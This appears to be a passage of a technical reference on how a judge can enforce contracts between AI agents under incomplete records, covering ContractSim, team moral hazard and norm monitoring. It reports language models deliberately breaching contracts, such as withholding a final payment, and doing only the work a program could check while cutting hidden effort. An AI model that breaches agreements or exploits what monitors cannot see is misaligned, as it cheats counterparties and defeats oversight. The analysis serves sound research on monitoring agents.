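|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo mines 12 | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| Gizmo mines 11 and misses 1 | Breached | Breached | Breached |
| Gizmo mines 11, Glitch takes 1 | Breached | Excused | Complied |
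| Gizmo mines 5, Glitch takes 1, 6 remain | Breached | Excused | Breached |

Test A follows the contract's wording most closely, but it lets Glitch put Gizmo in breach by taking a single piece of iron. Test B prevents this, but once Glitch takes one piece, Gizmo no longer has to mine the other 11. Test C gives sensible answers in all four rows. It still needs a companion rule against Glitch taking iron, because Gizmo would pass Test C even if Glitch took all 12 pieces.

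Gizmo fails all three tests by missing one piece of iron, but it isn't obvious that this should count as a breach. The piece may have been hidden behind stone, and "all the raw iron" could mean all the iron that Gizmo could reasonably find. The miss also harms only Gizmo, costing it 4 emeralds, while Glitch still receives 11. Perhaps the term was meant only to reserve the iron for Gizmo, not to require Gizmo to collect it. On that reading, Gizmo cannot breach the term, but Glitch would breach it by taking a piece.

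Accidents raise a similar difficulty. If Gizmo unintentionally breaks a diamond block while digging for iron, Glitch can mine at most five of the six diamonds. Under a literal test of "Glitch will mine all the diamonds", Glitch is then in breach because of something Gizmo did. A counter records the broken block but not whether Gizmo meant to break it. The contract also doesn't specify whether Gizmo can make up for the accident by giving Glitch the diamond. That would work if the promise is about who ends up with the diamonds, but not if it is about who mines them.

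The mining term also has no deadline. The payment is due at the end of the scenario, and it would be natural to assume the mining is too. A judge who assumed this could not fault Gizmo for having mined no iron with a minute left.

### Supplier contracts in free text

Sajja and colleagues tested every stage from negotiation to compliance in a simulation called ContractSim. In its main setting, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, three times in each of six environments. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations.

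Gemini 3.6 Flash then translated each agreement into a structured record with three prices, 15 delivery quantities and six payments. The record can also include four kinds of contingency clause, which set out what happens if something goes wrong. The model was not given the parties' private valuations or the later events, so these could not bias the translation towards the outcome one side would like. Sajja and colleagues checked the 159 translations by hand and found them all accurate.

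This is a good result for a fairly easy kind of contract. The negotiating agents had instructions to state every price, quantity and payment as an explicit whole number. They also left out contingency clauses, so the check mostly tested whether the translator could copy 24 numbers into the right places. Four of the accepted contracts contained inconsistent arithmetic. The translator reproduced the contradictions instead of repairing them, which is accurate but leaves a judge with contradictory terms.

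Contingency clauses are harder to apply. Sajja and colleagues wrote some into a separate set of contracts for testing performance. In one of these, the caterer owes two pizzas, two pastas and two soups in every delivery week. Pizzas cost $10 each. The caterer may replace a pizza with two pastas if it still delivers at least one of each dish and the extra pastas make up for every missing pizza. The table shows how the clauses apply to different deliveries in week 4.

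| Pizzas, pastas, soups | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | The caterer has met its obligation |
| 1, 4, 2 | The caterer has met its obligation, because two extra pastas replace the missing pizza |
| 1, 3, 2 | The caterer is one pizza short, because partial replacement earns no credit |

The shortage in the last row is not yet a violation, because a rollover clause adds the missing pizza to the next delivery. The caterer now owes three pizzas in week 6. If it delivers them along with the other dishes, it has made up the shortage. If it delivers only two, it has been short in two consecutive delivery weeks, which violates the contract. The same shortage in week 10 would be a violation immediately, because no later delivery remains.

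The customer can also deduct the price of a missing pizza from its next payment. After a shortage in week 4, this reduces the week 5 payment from $12 to $2. After a shortage in week 8, the next payment is $1, so the customer can deduct only $1 and loses the rest. The contract's wording is enough to decide all these cases, but a judge has to track past shortages and read several clauses together to apply it.

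Sajja and colleagues then measured how often models kept such contracts. They used 180 contracts of their own instead of the 159 negotiated ones, and paired each model with a programmed partner that complied unless the model violated the contract first. They instructed the models only to maximise their own payoff. The table gives the share of games in which a model violated the contract when its partner had not yet done so.

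| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the unit of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol defected as a customer in 90% of games, but it met about 83% of its weekly obligations before any violation by the supplier. Both figures fit its usual behaviour of making the first five payments and withholding the sixth once it had received all the food. A judge that scores each week separately would call this customer mostly compliant, while one that applies C^ω to the whole record would find a breach in nearly every game.

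In the environments with random events, the models defected about as often when a careful agent could satisfy the contract 95% of the time as when it could do so only 55% of the time, so hard contracts do not explain the defections. Telling the models not to defect first, or that they would meet the same partner again, lowered defection rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

A preliminary analysis, in which a language model helped read the agents' reasoning, classed 93.6% of customer defections as deliberate but only 55.6% of supplier defections. This is plausible, since a customer only has to send the money, whereas a supplier has to plan its purchases around uncertain prices and losses. If the figures are about right, a judge that looks only at deliveries would treat many supplier mistakes like deliberate breaches. Whether it should depends on the contract. If the contract sets a smaller payment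 for honest failures, the judge would need evidence of intent, which the delivery record doesn't contain.

### When the terms are silent

Sajja and colleagues distinguish two ways a contract can be incomplete. It may allow several courses of action without choosing between them, or it may require something that turns out to be impossible. In either case, a judge can apply the words literally, add a term to fill the gap, or decline to give a verdict.

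The choice can greatly change how much one agent owes the other. Suppose Glitch mines all six diamonds and one piece of iron, and Gizmo mines the other 11 pieces of iron, which are worth 44 emeralds to it. The contract does not specify whether Gizmo still owes the full 11 emeralds.

| The judge's approach | Gizmo pays | Gizmo keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the payment term literally | 11 | 33 |
| Deduct the value of the missing iron | 7 | 37 |
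| Give no verdict, so nobody enforces the payment | 0 | 44 |

Literal reading is the most predictable, because both agents can work out in advance what they will owe and the judge has little room to favour either of them. But an agent can gain by finding conduct that the wording doesn't cover, and here Glitch would keep both the full payment and the iron. Literal reading can also give a trivial rule too much weight. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to score recorded sessions from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, whose policies forbid an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in 97–99% of the sessions in which it achieved the right outcome. The share of tasks it completed without a violation in all four attempts was zero with the rule included, and 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains with the rule left out.

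A judge who fills the gap can bring the result closer to what the parties wanted. Deducting 4 emeralds leaves Gizmo with 37, what it would have had if both sides had performed, and the catering contract has a clause that works this way. But Gizmo and Glitch never agreed to such a deduction. Another judge might deduct nothing because Gizmo suffered only a small loss, or cancel the whole payment because Glitch broke the deal. Agents therefore can't fully know what they are signing unless they can predict which term a judge will add.

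Refusing to give a verdict avoids inventing a term, and it is the honest answer if the words support no reading better than another. But refusing favors whoever holds the money, which in this example is Gizmo, who gains 11 emeralds. A contract that allows this outcome should specify where the money goes, for example by having both sides pay into a deposit that the enforcer divides in a fixed way.

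ContractSim's translator combines these approaches. It leaves a missing price or quantity blank, and the evaluation stops for any contract with a blank core term. If a rollover clause sets no limit, the translator adds a limit of two units per dish. A clause outside the four supported kinds stays in the text but has no effect on the test. Ignoring such clauses is riskier than reading the contract literally, because it can discard something the parties agreed on.

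Fixed defaults like those used for rollover seem the best general way to fill gaps in a contract, provided that the agents see them before they sign. The agents can then predict how a gap will be filled, and an agent that dislikes the default can negotiate a different term. But defaults only help with gaps that somebody foresaw, so a judge will still meet cases that neither the contract nor the defaults cover.

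### The cost of terms that cannot tell situations apart

Careful drafting cannot close some gaps in a contract, because the contract's language cannot refer to the relevant fact. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, contracts with such gaps always lose some welfare (the agents' total payoff).

The model groups possible states of the world into cells. A contract can depend on which cell the true state is in, but it must apply the same rule to every state in that cell. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states.

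For example, suppose some fishers share a lake, and wet and dry years are equally likely. They can catch a total of either 4 or 10. A catch of 4 is always worth 4. A catch of 10 is worth 10 in a wet year, but in a dry year it ruins the stock and is worth 0. The contract can set a cap but cannot mention the weather, and selfish fishers always take as much as it allows. A cap of 4 loses 6 in wet years, or 3 on average. A cap of 10 loses 4 in dry years, or 2 on average. The best available contract therefore loses 2 on average, whereas one that could refer to the weather would lose nothing.

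Huang and colleagues' general lower bound on the loss is p_min × γ, where p_min is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest amount of welfare that any wrong combination of actions loses in any state. In the example, the bound is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which happens to equal the actual loss. With many possible states, p_min would be tiny, so the bound proves that there is a loss but not that it is large.

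The proof is short because it relies mainly on one assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that, under every contract the language allows, there are states with positive probability in which no best combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination from which no agent gains by departing alone. Selfish agents cannot settle on a best outcome in those states, so they lose something there, and the average loss is positive. Coarse terms alone do not guarantee a loss. For example, a cap of 10 would cause none if the fishers had their own reasons to take less in dry years.

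Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Their result is therefore compatible with the theorem of Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, which concerns contracts that can depend on the full state and every action. Contracts in ordinary settings will usually be closer to the incomplete ones that Huang and colleagues describe.

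As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose building prosocial agents, which give weight to the others' payoffs as well as their own. Prosocial fishers would take 4 in a dry year even under a cap of 10. To test this, Huang and colleagues had five language models play versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chose whether to cooperate or defect and whether to make a high or low effort. The models negotiated contracts in ordinary language, and a coding agent turned each contract into a program that enforced it. The program could detect whether a player cooperated but not how much effort the player made.

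Under these contracts, models told to be selfish cooperated 82% of the time but scored only about 40% on the welfare measure. They followed the terms the program could check and put less effort into the rest. Models told to maximise the group's payoff scored 60 percentage points higher. When Huang and colleagues removed the effort choice, the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 16 points.

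Part of this result is unsurprising, because a model told to maximise the group's payoff has no reason to save effort at the group's expense. Huang and colleagues also point out that prosocial agents are vulnerable to a single selfish one. They did not measure how faithfully the programs matched the written contracts, so translation errors could account for some of the lost welfare. The difference was much smaller when effort was not hidden, which suggests that most of the loss arose because the programs could not detect hidden effort.

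## What the judge can observe in a shared environment

Exact contract terms do not help a judge who cannot find out what the parties did. In a shared environment, both the agents and chance change the same things, and the judge may see only the result.

The game Cleanup, the model for the Minecraft scenario of the same name, shows how much a contract can depend on good records. Its apples, like the Minecraft mushrooms, grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Agents are neither penalised nor rewarded for removing waste, so selfish agents eat apples and leave the cleaning to others. In *Get It in Writing*, the conference version of their work on formal contracts, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let the agents sign a contract that pays an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes, funded equally by the other agents. The contract works because the environment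 counts each agent's pieces separately, and without that count nobody would know whom to pay.

### One gauge and two cleaners

Suppose a river contains ten pieces of waste each morning, and two agents, North and South, each promise to remove four pieces a day. Each agent either keeps its promise or removes nothing. On some days, a storm washes in four more pieces. The judge's only evidence is a gauge that records the total at the end of each day.

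Suppose North fails to clean on 10% of days, South fails on 10%, and a storm comes on 10%, all independently. Each of these events leaves four extra pieces in the river.

| Waste at the end of the day | What happened | Share of days | Chance that North breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both cleaned and there was no storm | 72.9% | 0 |
| 6 | North failed, South failed or there was a storm | 24.3% | 1/3 |
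| 10 | Two of these three events happened | 2.7% | 2/3 |
| 14 | All three happened | 0.1% | 1 |

A judge who finds North in breach only when certain of it needs a reading of 14, and so catches just 1% of North's breaches. A judge who finds both agents in breach at any reading above 2 catches every breach, but also finds North in breach on 19% of the days when North cleaned, because a storm or a failure by South raised the reading.

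With more readings, the judge can tell a breach from bad luck, but not which agent committed it if both affect the gauge in the same way. If South stopped cleaning altogether, the gauge would never read 2 again, and after a month the judge could rule out the weather as the cause. But the readings would follow the same pattern if North had stopped instead. If the agents took turns, so that only one was responsible for the river each day, a long series of readings from the same gauge could show both whether there was a breach and who committed it.

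### When the resulting state identifies the culprit

Christoffersen and colleagues define a condition under which the state of the environment is enough to assign blame. Let *s* be the current state and π the agreed plan, which tells every agent what to do in each state. The transition function *T* gives the probability of each possible next state, and its support, written supp *T*, is the set of next states with a probability above zero. With *N* agents, deviations from the plan are detectable if, in every state *s*, the following *N* + 1 sets have no member in common:

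- supp *T*(*s*, π(*s*)), the states that can follow if everybody keeps to the plan;
- for each agent *i*, supp *T*(*s*, (*a*′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ(*s*))), the states that can follow if agent *i* takes some other action *a*′ᵢ while the rest keep to the plan.

Whether the river meets this condition depends on what the recorded state includes. Suppose each bank starts with five of the ten pieces, each agent can reach only its own bank, and a storm washes two more pieces onto each bank. The table compares recording only the total with recording separate counts for the north and south banks.

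| Conduct | Total recorded | North and south banks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 2 or 6 | (1, 1) or (3, 3) |
| Only North fails | 6 or 10 | (5, 1) or (7, 3) |
| Only South fails | 6 or 10 | (1, 5) or (3, 7) |

The total fails the condition because a reading of 6 appears in every row, and the last two rows are identical. The separate counts meet it because no pair appears in more than one row. If the day ends at (7, 3), North failed and there was a storm. The judge can work this out without having watched anybody, using only the states before and after, the plan, and an accurate model of how the environment changes.

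Chance therefore does not always prevent attribution. In this example, it would if a storm could drop four pieces on the north bank alone, since (5, 1) would then appear in the first two rows. The condition would fail even if such a storm came only once a century, because it depends on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. A judge willing to accept a small risk of error could still rely on the counts.

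In the main theorem on formal contracts, this condition allows the contract to set payments from the current and next states, without a record of anyone's actions. With 50 states and four agents that have ten actions each, the contract needs 2,500 entries per agent instead of 500,000. Christoffersen and colleagues describe the saving as a factor equal to the number of joint actions, which would be 10,000 here. However, the actual factor is 200, which is the number of joint actions divided by the number of states. A game with more states than joint actions would give no saving.

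A judge can apply some of the contracts in their experiments using only a snapshot of the state. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance waits behind slower cars on the way to a merge. The contract pays each car in proportion to its distance behind the ambulance when the ambulance crosses, and charges a car that is still ahead. Each position belongs to one car, so the judge doesn't have to work out which car is responsible. In Harvest, by contrast, an agent pays for eating an apple that has fewer than four others nearby, and a count of the remaining apples would not show who ate it.

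The condition covers only agents that break a contract alone. This is enough for an equilibrium, but a judge may also face agents that break one together. If North and South could each do half the job, they would leave (3, 3) on a dry day, which is also what they would leave after a storm if both had cleaned properly.

### Paying a team from its total output

The economics paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that when a team's total output is the only record, no rule for dividing all of it among the members can make efficient effort an equilibrium. "Moral hazard" is the temptation to do less when others cannot see one's effort.

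*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof. Each agent *i* chooses an effort *a*ᵢ at a private cost *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), and the efforts together produce an output *x*. A sharing rule pays agent *i* *s*ᵢ(*x*), and these payments must add up to *x*. Efficient effort maximises the surplus, which is output minus the agents' total costs.

For example, suppose two agents produce *x* = *a*₁ + *a*₂, where *a*ᵢ is each agent's effort and costs it *a*ᵢ²/2. At the margin, each unit of effort adds 1 to output and *a*ᵢ to cost, so each agent should work until *a*ᵢ = 1. Output is then 2, costs total 1, and the surplus is 1. If the agents split the output equally, each bears the whole cost of its effort but receives only half of what that effort adds. Each therefore stops at *a*ᵢ = 0.5, and the surplus falls to 0.75.

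Changing the shares does not solve the problem. An agent will work up to the efficient level only if its pay rises by 1 for each extra unit of output. Both agents would need this, but there is only one extra unit to share. This argument rules out smooth sharing rules. Border points out that a rule can also jump, for instance by imposing a heavy fine when output falls just below a target.

The full proof covers these rules too. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount ε. Any agent could have caused this, so the rule must cut everybody's pay by enough to deter each of them. At the efficient level, the effort behind the last ε of output costs about ε, so each of the *n* agents must lose at least about ε, and total pay must fall by at least about *n*ε. But the rule must also pay out all the remaining output, so total pay can fall by only ε. With more than one agent,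 the rule cannot meet both requirements.

Formal contracts face the same restriction because their transfers sum to zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the players' payoffs total −2 if both cooperate, −3 if one defects and −4 if both do. Suppose the judge learns only this total, and the contract makes Row pay Column an amount *p* whenever the total is −3. Row gains 1 by defecting against a cooperating partner, so *p* must be at least 1 to deter it. But Row must also pay Column when Column is the defector, whereas deterring Column would require Column to pay Row. Adding a transfer when both cooperate does not help either, because it makes defection less tempting for one player and more tempting for the other.

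The contract with the 1.5 penalty works because the player who pays is always the one who defected. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues is compatible with Holmstrom's result for the same reason. Their contracts can depend on the actions or on a state that identifies a player who deviates alone.

A judge could also blame someone without knowing who was responsible. Rasmusen (1987) introduces Holmstrom's theorem with Mark Twain's claim that France had few railway accidents because someone had to hang for each one. Choosing whom to blame at random would not deter two agents that maximise expected reward under a zero-sum contract, because each would be as likely to receive the fine as to pay it.

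### An outside party who takes the money

Efficient effort becomes possible if the agents can lose money to somebody outside the team. In the example with an efficient output of 2, each agent could receive 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, with an outsider keeping the rest. An agent that does its part earns 1 at a cost of 0.5. Falling short would save it at most 0.5 and lose it the whole payment, so neither agent gains by slacking. The outsider receives nothing as long as the team reaches the target. Holmstrom concludes that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their workers.

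The same change would make the Prisoner's Dilemma contract work when the judge sees only the total. If both players pay 1.5 to an outsider whenever the total is −3, a lone defector gets −1.5 instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating. The cooperating partner gets −4.5. This unfair outcome never occurs if the fine deters defection and only defection can lower the total. On the river, a similar fine would punish both agents after every storm, even if both had cleaned.

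Group punishment can also fail because, under the rule with the target of 2, both agents doing nothing is an equilibrium too. One agent working alone would have to spend 2 to earn 1. Another weakness is that the outsider profits when the team misses the target. If output is 1.9, the outsider keeps all of it, so it could pay one agent 1.2 to work slightly less and still keep 0.7. Whoever collects the fines therefore gains when the team fails, and should not also be the judge.

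Better records can remove the need for an outsider. Battaglini shows in *Joint Production in Teams* that full division and efficiency are generally compatible if output has enough separate dimensions. If each of *n* agents chooses a single level of effort, the number of output dimensions must exceed *n*/(*n* − 1), so two agents need three dimensions and any larger team needs two. In the river example with separate bank counts, two dimensions are enough for two agents because each agent affects only one of the counts.

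Team members may also have useful private information. *How to share it out* (2017) studies teams whose members first share this information and then choose how much effort to make. It finds that a simple contract based on rankings can produce both honest communication and efficient effort in a wide range of situations, even though the team can observe only its joint output.

### What another measurement adds

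The informativeness principle in Holmstrom's 1979 paper *Moral Hazard and Observability* holds that a new measurement is worth using in a contract if it carries information about the agent's effort that the existing measurements lack. Formally, a measurement *y* adds nothing to output *x* if, once *x* is known, the probabilities of the different values of *y* do not depend on effort. The principle comes from a model with one employer and one risk-averse worker, but the reasoning also applies to the evidence a judge uses.

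A rain gauge, for example, helps the judge determine whether North cleaned, but only when combined with the waste gauge. If the river holds six pieces of waste after a storm, both agents cleaned. If it holds six after a dry day, one of them failed to clean, and the chance that it was North is one half. Without the rain gauge, the judge could conclude only that the probability that North breached is one third. A second waste gauge would add no information if the first was accurate.

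The principle also explains when it helps to compare agents. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1981), an earlier version of the 1982 article, shows that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information. Three pieces left on the north bank look like poor work if the judge sees only that bank, but finding three on the south bank too suggests a storm. If the weather affected each bank separately, South's count would give the judge no information about North's effort. A contract that rewarded the cleaner bank would then just make each agent's pay depend on the other's luck.

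Whether a storm excuses North depends on what North promised, as with the caterer's spoiled ingredients. Rain gauge readings are relevant only if the contract covers effort or makes an exception for storms.

### What the parties know and what they can prove

North may work beside South and see that South is not cleaning. Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a court. South's failure to clean is observable but not verifiable if the judge knows only the total waste, North's accusation and South's denial. The judge then cannot enforce a term that fines South for this, even though both parties know that South did not clean.

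Without a judge, an agent can still act on what it observes. North can stop cleaning, or refuse to sign another contract with South. Sajja, Zimmermann and their co-authors define a "rational conditional complier", which keeps the contract until it observes a violation by the other party, then switches to its best response against an exploiter. The agent doesn't have to prove the violation, but it judges its own case, and a mistaken observation can end a contract that both sides were keeping.

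Only one party can observe some relevant facts, such as the caterer's private supply conditions in ContractSim. In a simulated environment, these limits are partly a design choice. If the designers recorded North's view of the river in a log that neither agent could alter, the judge could verify South's idleness.

### Combining monitors or weakening the rule

Computer scientists have studied incomplete evidence in research on norm monitoring. A norm is a rule that requires or forbids some conduct, and the terms of a contract are norms that the parties have accepted. Much of the early work assumed that monitors could observe everything. Methods that drop this assumption either improve the monitor, change the norm, or infer what the monitor missed.

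*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) analyses different types of monitor and how to combine them. Monitors that each miss some violations may together detect every violation of a given set of norms. For example, a camera on the north bank can't show whether South cleaned, but a second camera on the south bank can. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) examines where to place monitors on a limited budget.

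If better monitoring is impractical, the norm can be changed instead. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) start from a monitor that can test only certain yes-or-no properties of each state. The monitor cannot distinguish two courses of events if the tests give the same results at every step. It reports a violation if every course of events consistent with the results violates the norm, and compliance if none does. Otherwise it reports "undefined".

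Alechina and colleagues give the example of a road with a 60 mph limit, on which cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. A car at 80 is therefore judged in violation, but the verdict for a car at 60 or 70 is undefined because the camera can't distinguish the two speeds. It can never confirm that a driver obeyed the limit. Alechina and colleagues therefore replace the norm with one that the camera can check perfectly, which here forbids only speeds above 70.

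They show how to construct the best replacement for any norm of this kind. For an obligation, the method narrows the circumstances in which it applies and the events that count as its deadline, and widens what counts as performance. For a prohibition, it narrows the circumstances and the forbidden conduct, and widens the events that end the prohibition. Anything that violates the new norm also violates the old one, so nobody is punished unfairly. No other replacement that meets this requirement misses fewer violations. Computing the best replacement can take exponential time.

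The drawback is that agents can learn what the monitor checks. Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms are really in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But a selfish driver who knows which norms are in force will drive at 70. On the river, a rule that uses only the total and never wrongly finds a breach would find North in breach only at 14 pieces, so it would do little to deter North.

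### Reconstructing what the monitor missed

Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, leave both the norm and the cameras unchanged. They argue that the norm cannot always be changed, and give contracts and laws as examples. This holds for a contract already in force, but parties who know what the judge will be able to see can choose checkable terms before they sign.

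Their method infers unobserved actions from observed ones. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot from entering an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some corridors. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, but no camera covers the other two robots' moves. In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving a.

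Robot 3 was in e before the first step and in a afterwards, so it must have moved from e to a. Robot 1 occupied a at the start of that step, so robot 3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an "identified" violation. Robot 2 could only have gone from d to a or e, and other robots occupied both offices, so it must have broken the norm too. They call this a "discovered" violation, because the monitor cannot tell which move robot 2 made. A monitor that considered only recorded moves would have missed both violations.

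Criado and Such compare two ways to automate this reasoning. Full reconstruction lists all combinations of moves that fit the evidence and keeps only the moves that appear in every one. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so they also propose a faster approximation that checks each robot's possible moves separately. They tested the approximation in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots moving at random. The table gives the share of violations found.

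| Corridors with cameras | Recorded moves only | Approximation: identified | Approximation: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 60% of the corridors, reconstruction raised the total from 55% to 81%. In scenarios small enough for full reconstruction, the approximation did about as well. In a separate set of randomly generated environments with several norms and interdependent actions, full reconstruction found about a fifth more than the approximation.

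The gain is much larger when the agents have few options. In buildings with as few corridors as the simulation allowed, the approximation identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% from recorded moves alone. With corridors between all the offices, it identified 49% and discovered another 7%, compared with 42% from recorded moves alone. An agent that can write and run its own programs has far more possible actions than a robot in a corridor, so reconstruction will probably reveal much less about what it did.

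The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that only the agents' actions change the state. Under these assumptions, it never reports a violation that did not happen. Storms break the second assumption. A monitor that ignored them would conclude from six pieces of waste that an agent had failed to clean, even if both agents had kept their promises.

Partial records also affect promises to act and promises to refrain in opposite ways. Under Criado and Such's rules, a monitor that sees only some of the agents' actions can confirm that an agent fulfilled an obligation but not that it violated one. For a prohibition, it can confirm a violation but not compliance. If North promised to clean, one recording of it cleaning proves that it cleaned, but a recording that doesn't show it cleaning proves nothing if North could have been working out of view. If North promised not to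 dump waste, one recording of it dumping proves a breach, but no number of recordings without dumping proves that it never dumped any. The judge can sometimes infer what happened from the resulting state. Otherwise, it has to return "cannot yet be judged", or the contract has to specify who loses when the record is incomplete.

The judge also can't tell from a violation alone who was responsible for it. Every robot had to move, and Robot 2 had only forbidden moves available. Criado and Such note that in such a case the norm may be badly designed, or the agent may have put itself in a position where it could not comply. The judge would need the earlier history to tell which explanation is right.

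### Logs, snapshots, sensors and reports

The evidence available to a judge usually comes from several kinds of record, each with its own gaps.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which agent did what, and when | Actions outside the logged system, and whether an action had its intended effect |
| State snapshot | The result at one moment | Who caused it, and changes that somebody reversed earlier |
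| Sensor | Conduct or conditions within its range | Everything outside its range, and differences too fine for it to detect |
| Agent's own report | Private facts, such as losses and intentions | Anything that the agent gains by leaving out |

Action logs are usually the best evidence for assigning blame because they show which agent acted. But a log may record that North issued four commands to remove waste without recording that two of them failed. A snapshot of the north bank would reveal the failures. Logs also miss actions taken outside the logged system, but indirect evidence can help the judge detect these. Criado and Such mention black-market sales, which the authorities cannot observe directly, although they can detect the money laundering that follows.

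Choosing sensors can mean trading coverage for precision. Alechina and colleagues compare a few accurate speed cameras with more numerous cameras that are cheaper but less accurate. The accurate cameras can enforce the exact limit in a few places, while the cheaper ones can enforce a looser limit along more of the road. For a contract, the better choice depends on whether small breaches matter and whether the agents can misbehave where the sensors don't reach.

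An agent's report may be the only evidence of why it failed, but it is also the easiest evidence to falsify. For example, a caterer that bought too little food to save money can claim that the food spoiled. A report is more credible if it goes against the agent's interest or if independent evidence supports it, as when a rain gauge confirms North's claim that there was a storm. A log that the agent can edit is no more credible than its report.

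The parties can often avoid these difficulties by promising actions that leave separate evidence of what each party did. North and South could each promise to put four pieces of waste a day into their own bin. The judge would count the contents of the two bins, and a storm would not change either count. But the agents could fill their bins with rubbish from elsewhere or take pieces from each other. The contract would have to forbid this, and the judge could not confirm from an incomplete record that they had obeyed.

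## How wrong verdicts change the incentive to comply

A judge working from incomplete records will sometimes reach the wrong verdict. Agents may still keep a contract under such a judge if defecting makes a finding of breach sufficiently more likely. The increase required depends on the size of the transfer.

### The deterrence condition

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Suppose a contract requires a player found in breach to pay *t* to the other. The judge finds a player in breach with probability *d* if it defected and with probability *f* if it cooperated.

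If Row defects, it gains 1 and pays *td* on average. If it cooperates, it still pays *tf* on average because of wrongful breach verdicts. Defecting therefore adds *td* − *tf* to what Row expects to pay. Row may also receive *t* from Column, but that depends on the verdict about Column, not on what Row does. If the agents are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff, cooperation is dominant when

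*t*(*d* − *f*) > 1.

This condition and the examples based on it are this reference's own calculation. The table applies it to three judges.

| *d* | *f* | *t* must exceed | Advantage of cooperating when *t* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.67 | −0.10 |

The 1.5 contract works with a perfect judge and barely works with the second judge. It fails with the third, which misses only one more breach in ten than the second.

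Both kinds of error weaken deterrence equally, because only the difference between *d* and *f* matters. The transfer must exceed 1.25 whether the judge misses 20% of breaches and never blames a cooperator, or catches every breach but blames 20% of cooperators. Missed breaches let some defectors avoid the transfer. Wrongful verdicts mean that an agent may have to pay even if it cooperates, so it has less to lose by defecting.

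Law and economics has the same result for fines. In the model in *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), the authorities catch a person with probability *p*, then wrongly clear a violator with probability ε₁ or wrongly fine a non-violator with probability ε₂. A person breaks the law if the gain exceeds (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)*p* times the fine, which is the condition above with *d* = *p*(1 − ε₁) and *f* = *p*ε₂. Polinsky and Shavell credit a 1986 paper by Ivan Png with emphasising that both errors reduce deterrence.

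The condition assumes that Row's conduct doesn't affect the verdict on Column. This assumption fails for the river with a single gauge if the judge finds both agents in breach whenever the reading is above 2. That judge catches every breach, but the agents then owe each other the same amount, so the payments cancel and neither agent has a reason to clean.

### What a larger transfer can repair

As long as *d* exceeds *f*, a large enough transfer can make up for the judge's errors. It must be 1/(*d* − *f*) times the transfer that would be enough under a perfect judge. If *d* equals *f*, the verdict is unrelated to the agent's conduct and no transfer works. If *f* is greater than *d*, the contract rewards defection.

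A drafter who doesn't know how much an agent would gain by defecting can base the fine on the harm instead, using Polinsky and Shavell's basic formula. If an act causes $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch 25% of offenders, the fine should be $4,000. Offenders then pay $1,000 on average, which equals the harm, so people commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's defection lowers Column's payoff by 2. With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the matching transfer is 2/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 2.86. This is twice the minimum needed to deter defection, so it would still deter an agent whose gain is somewhat larger than expected.

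The most obvious limit on larger transfers is what an agent can pay. If Row can pay at most 1.5, no contract will deter it unless *d* − *f* exceeds two thirds. This limit does not arise in the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, which allows transfers up to *R*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. An agent may therefore have to hand over as much as it could earn in the whole game, which an agent with a fixed budget or deposit could not promise.

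Larger transfers also expose cooperating agents to more risk. Suppose both players cooperate under the second judge in the table. In 82% of games neither makes a net payment, in 9% Row pays Column, and in 9% Column pays Row. Each player averages −1 whatever the transfer, but with a transfer of 10 it sometimes ends at −11 and sometimes at 9. A risk-averse agent, which would accept a lower average in return for more certainty, might prefer the −2 it gets for sure without a contract. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that because people who obey the law usually far outnumber those who break it, sparing them the risk of a mistaken fine can justify a much lower fine.

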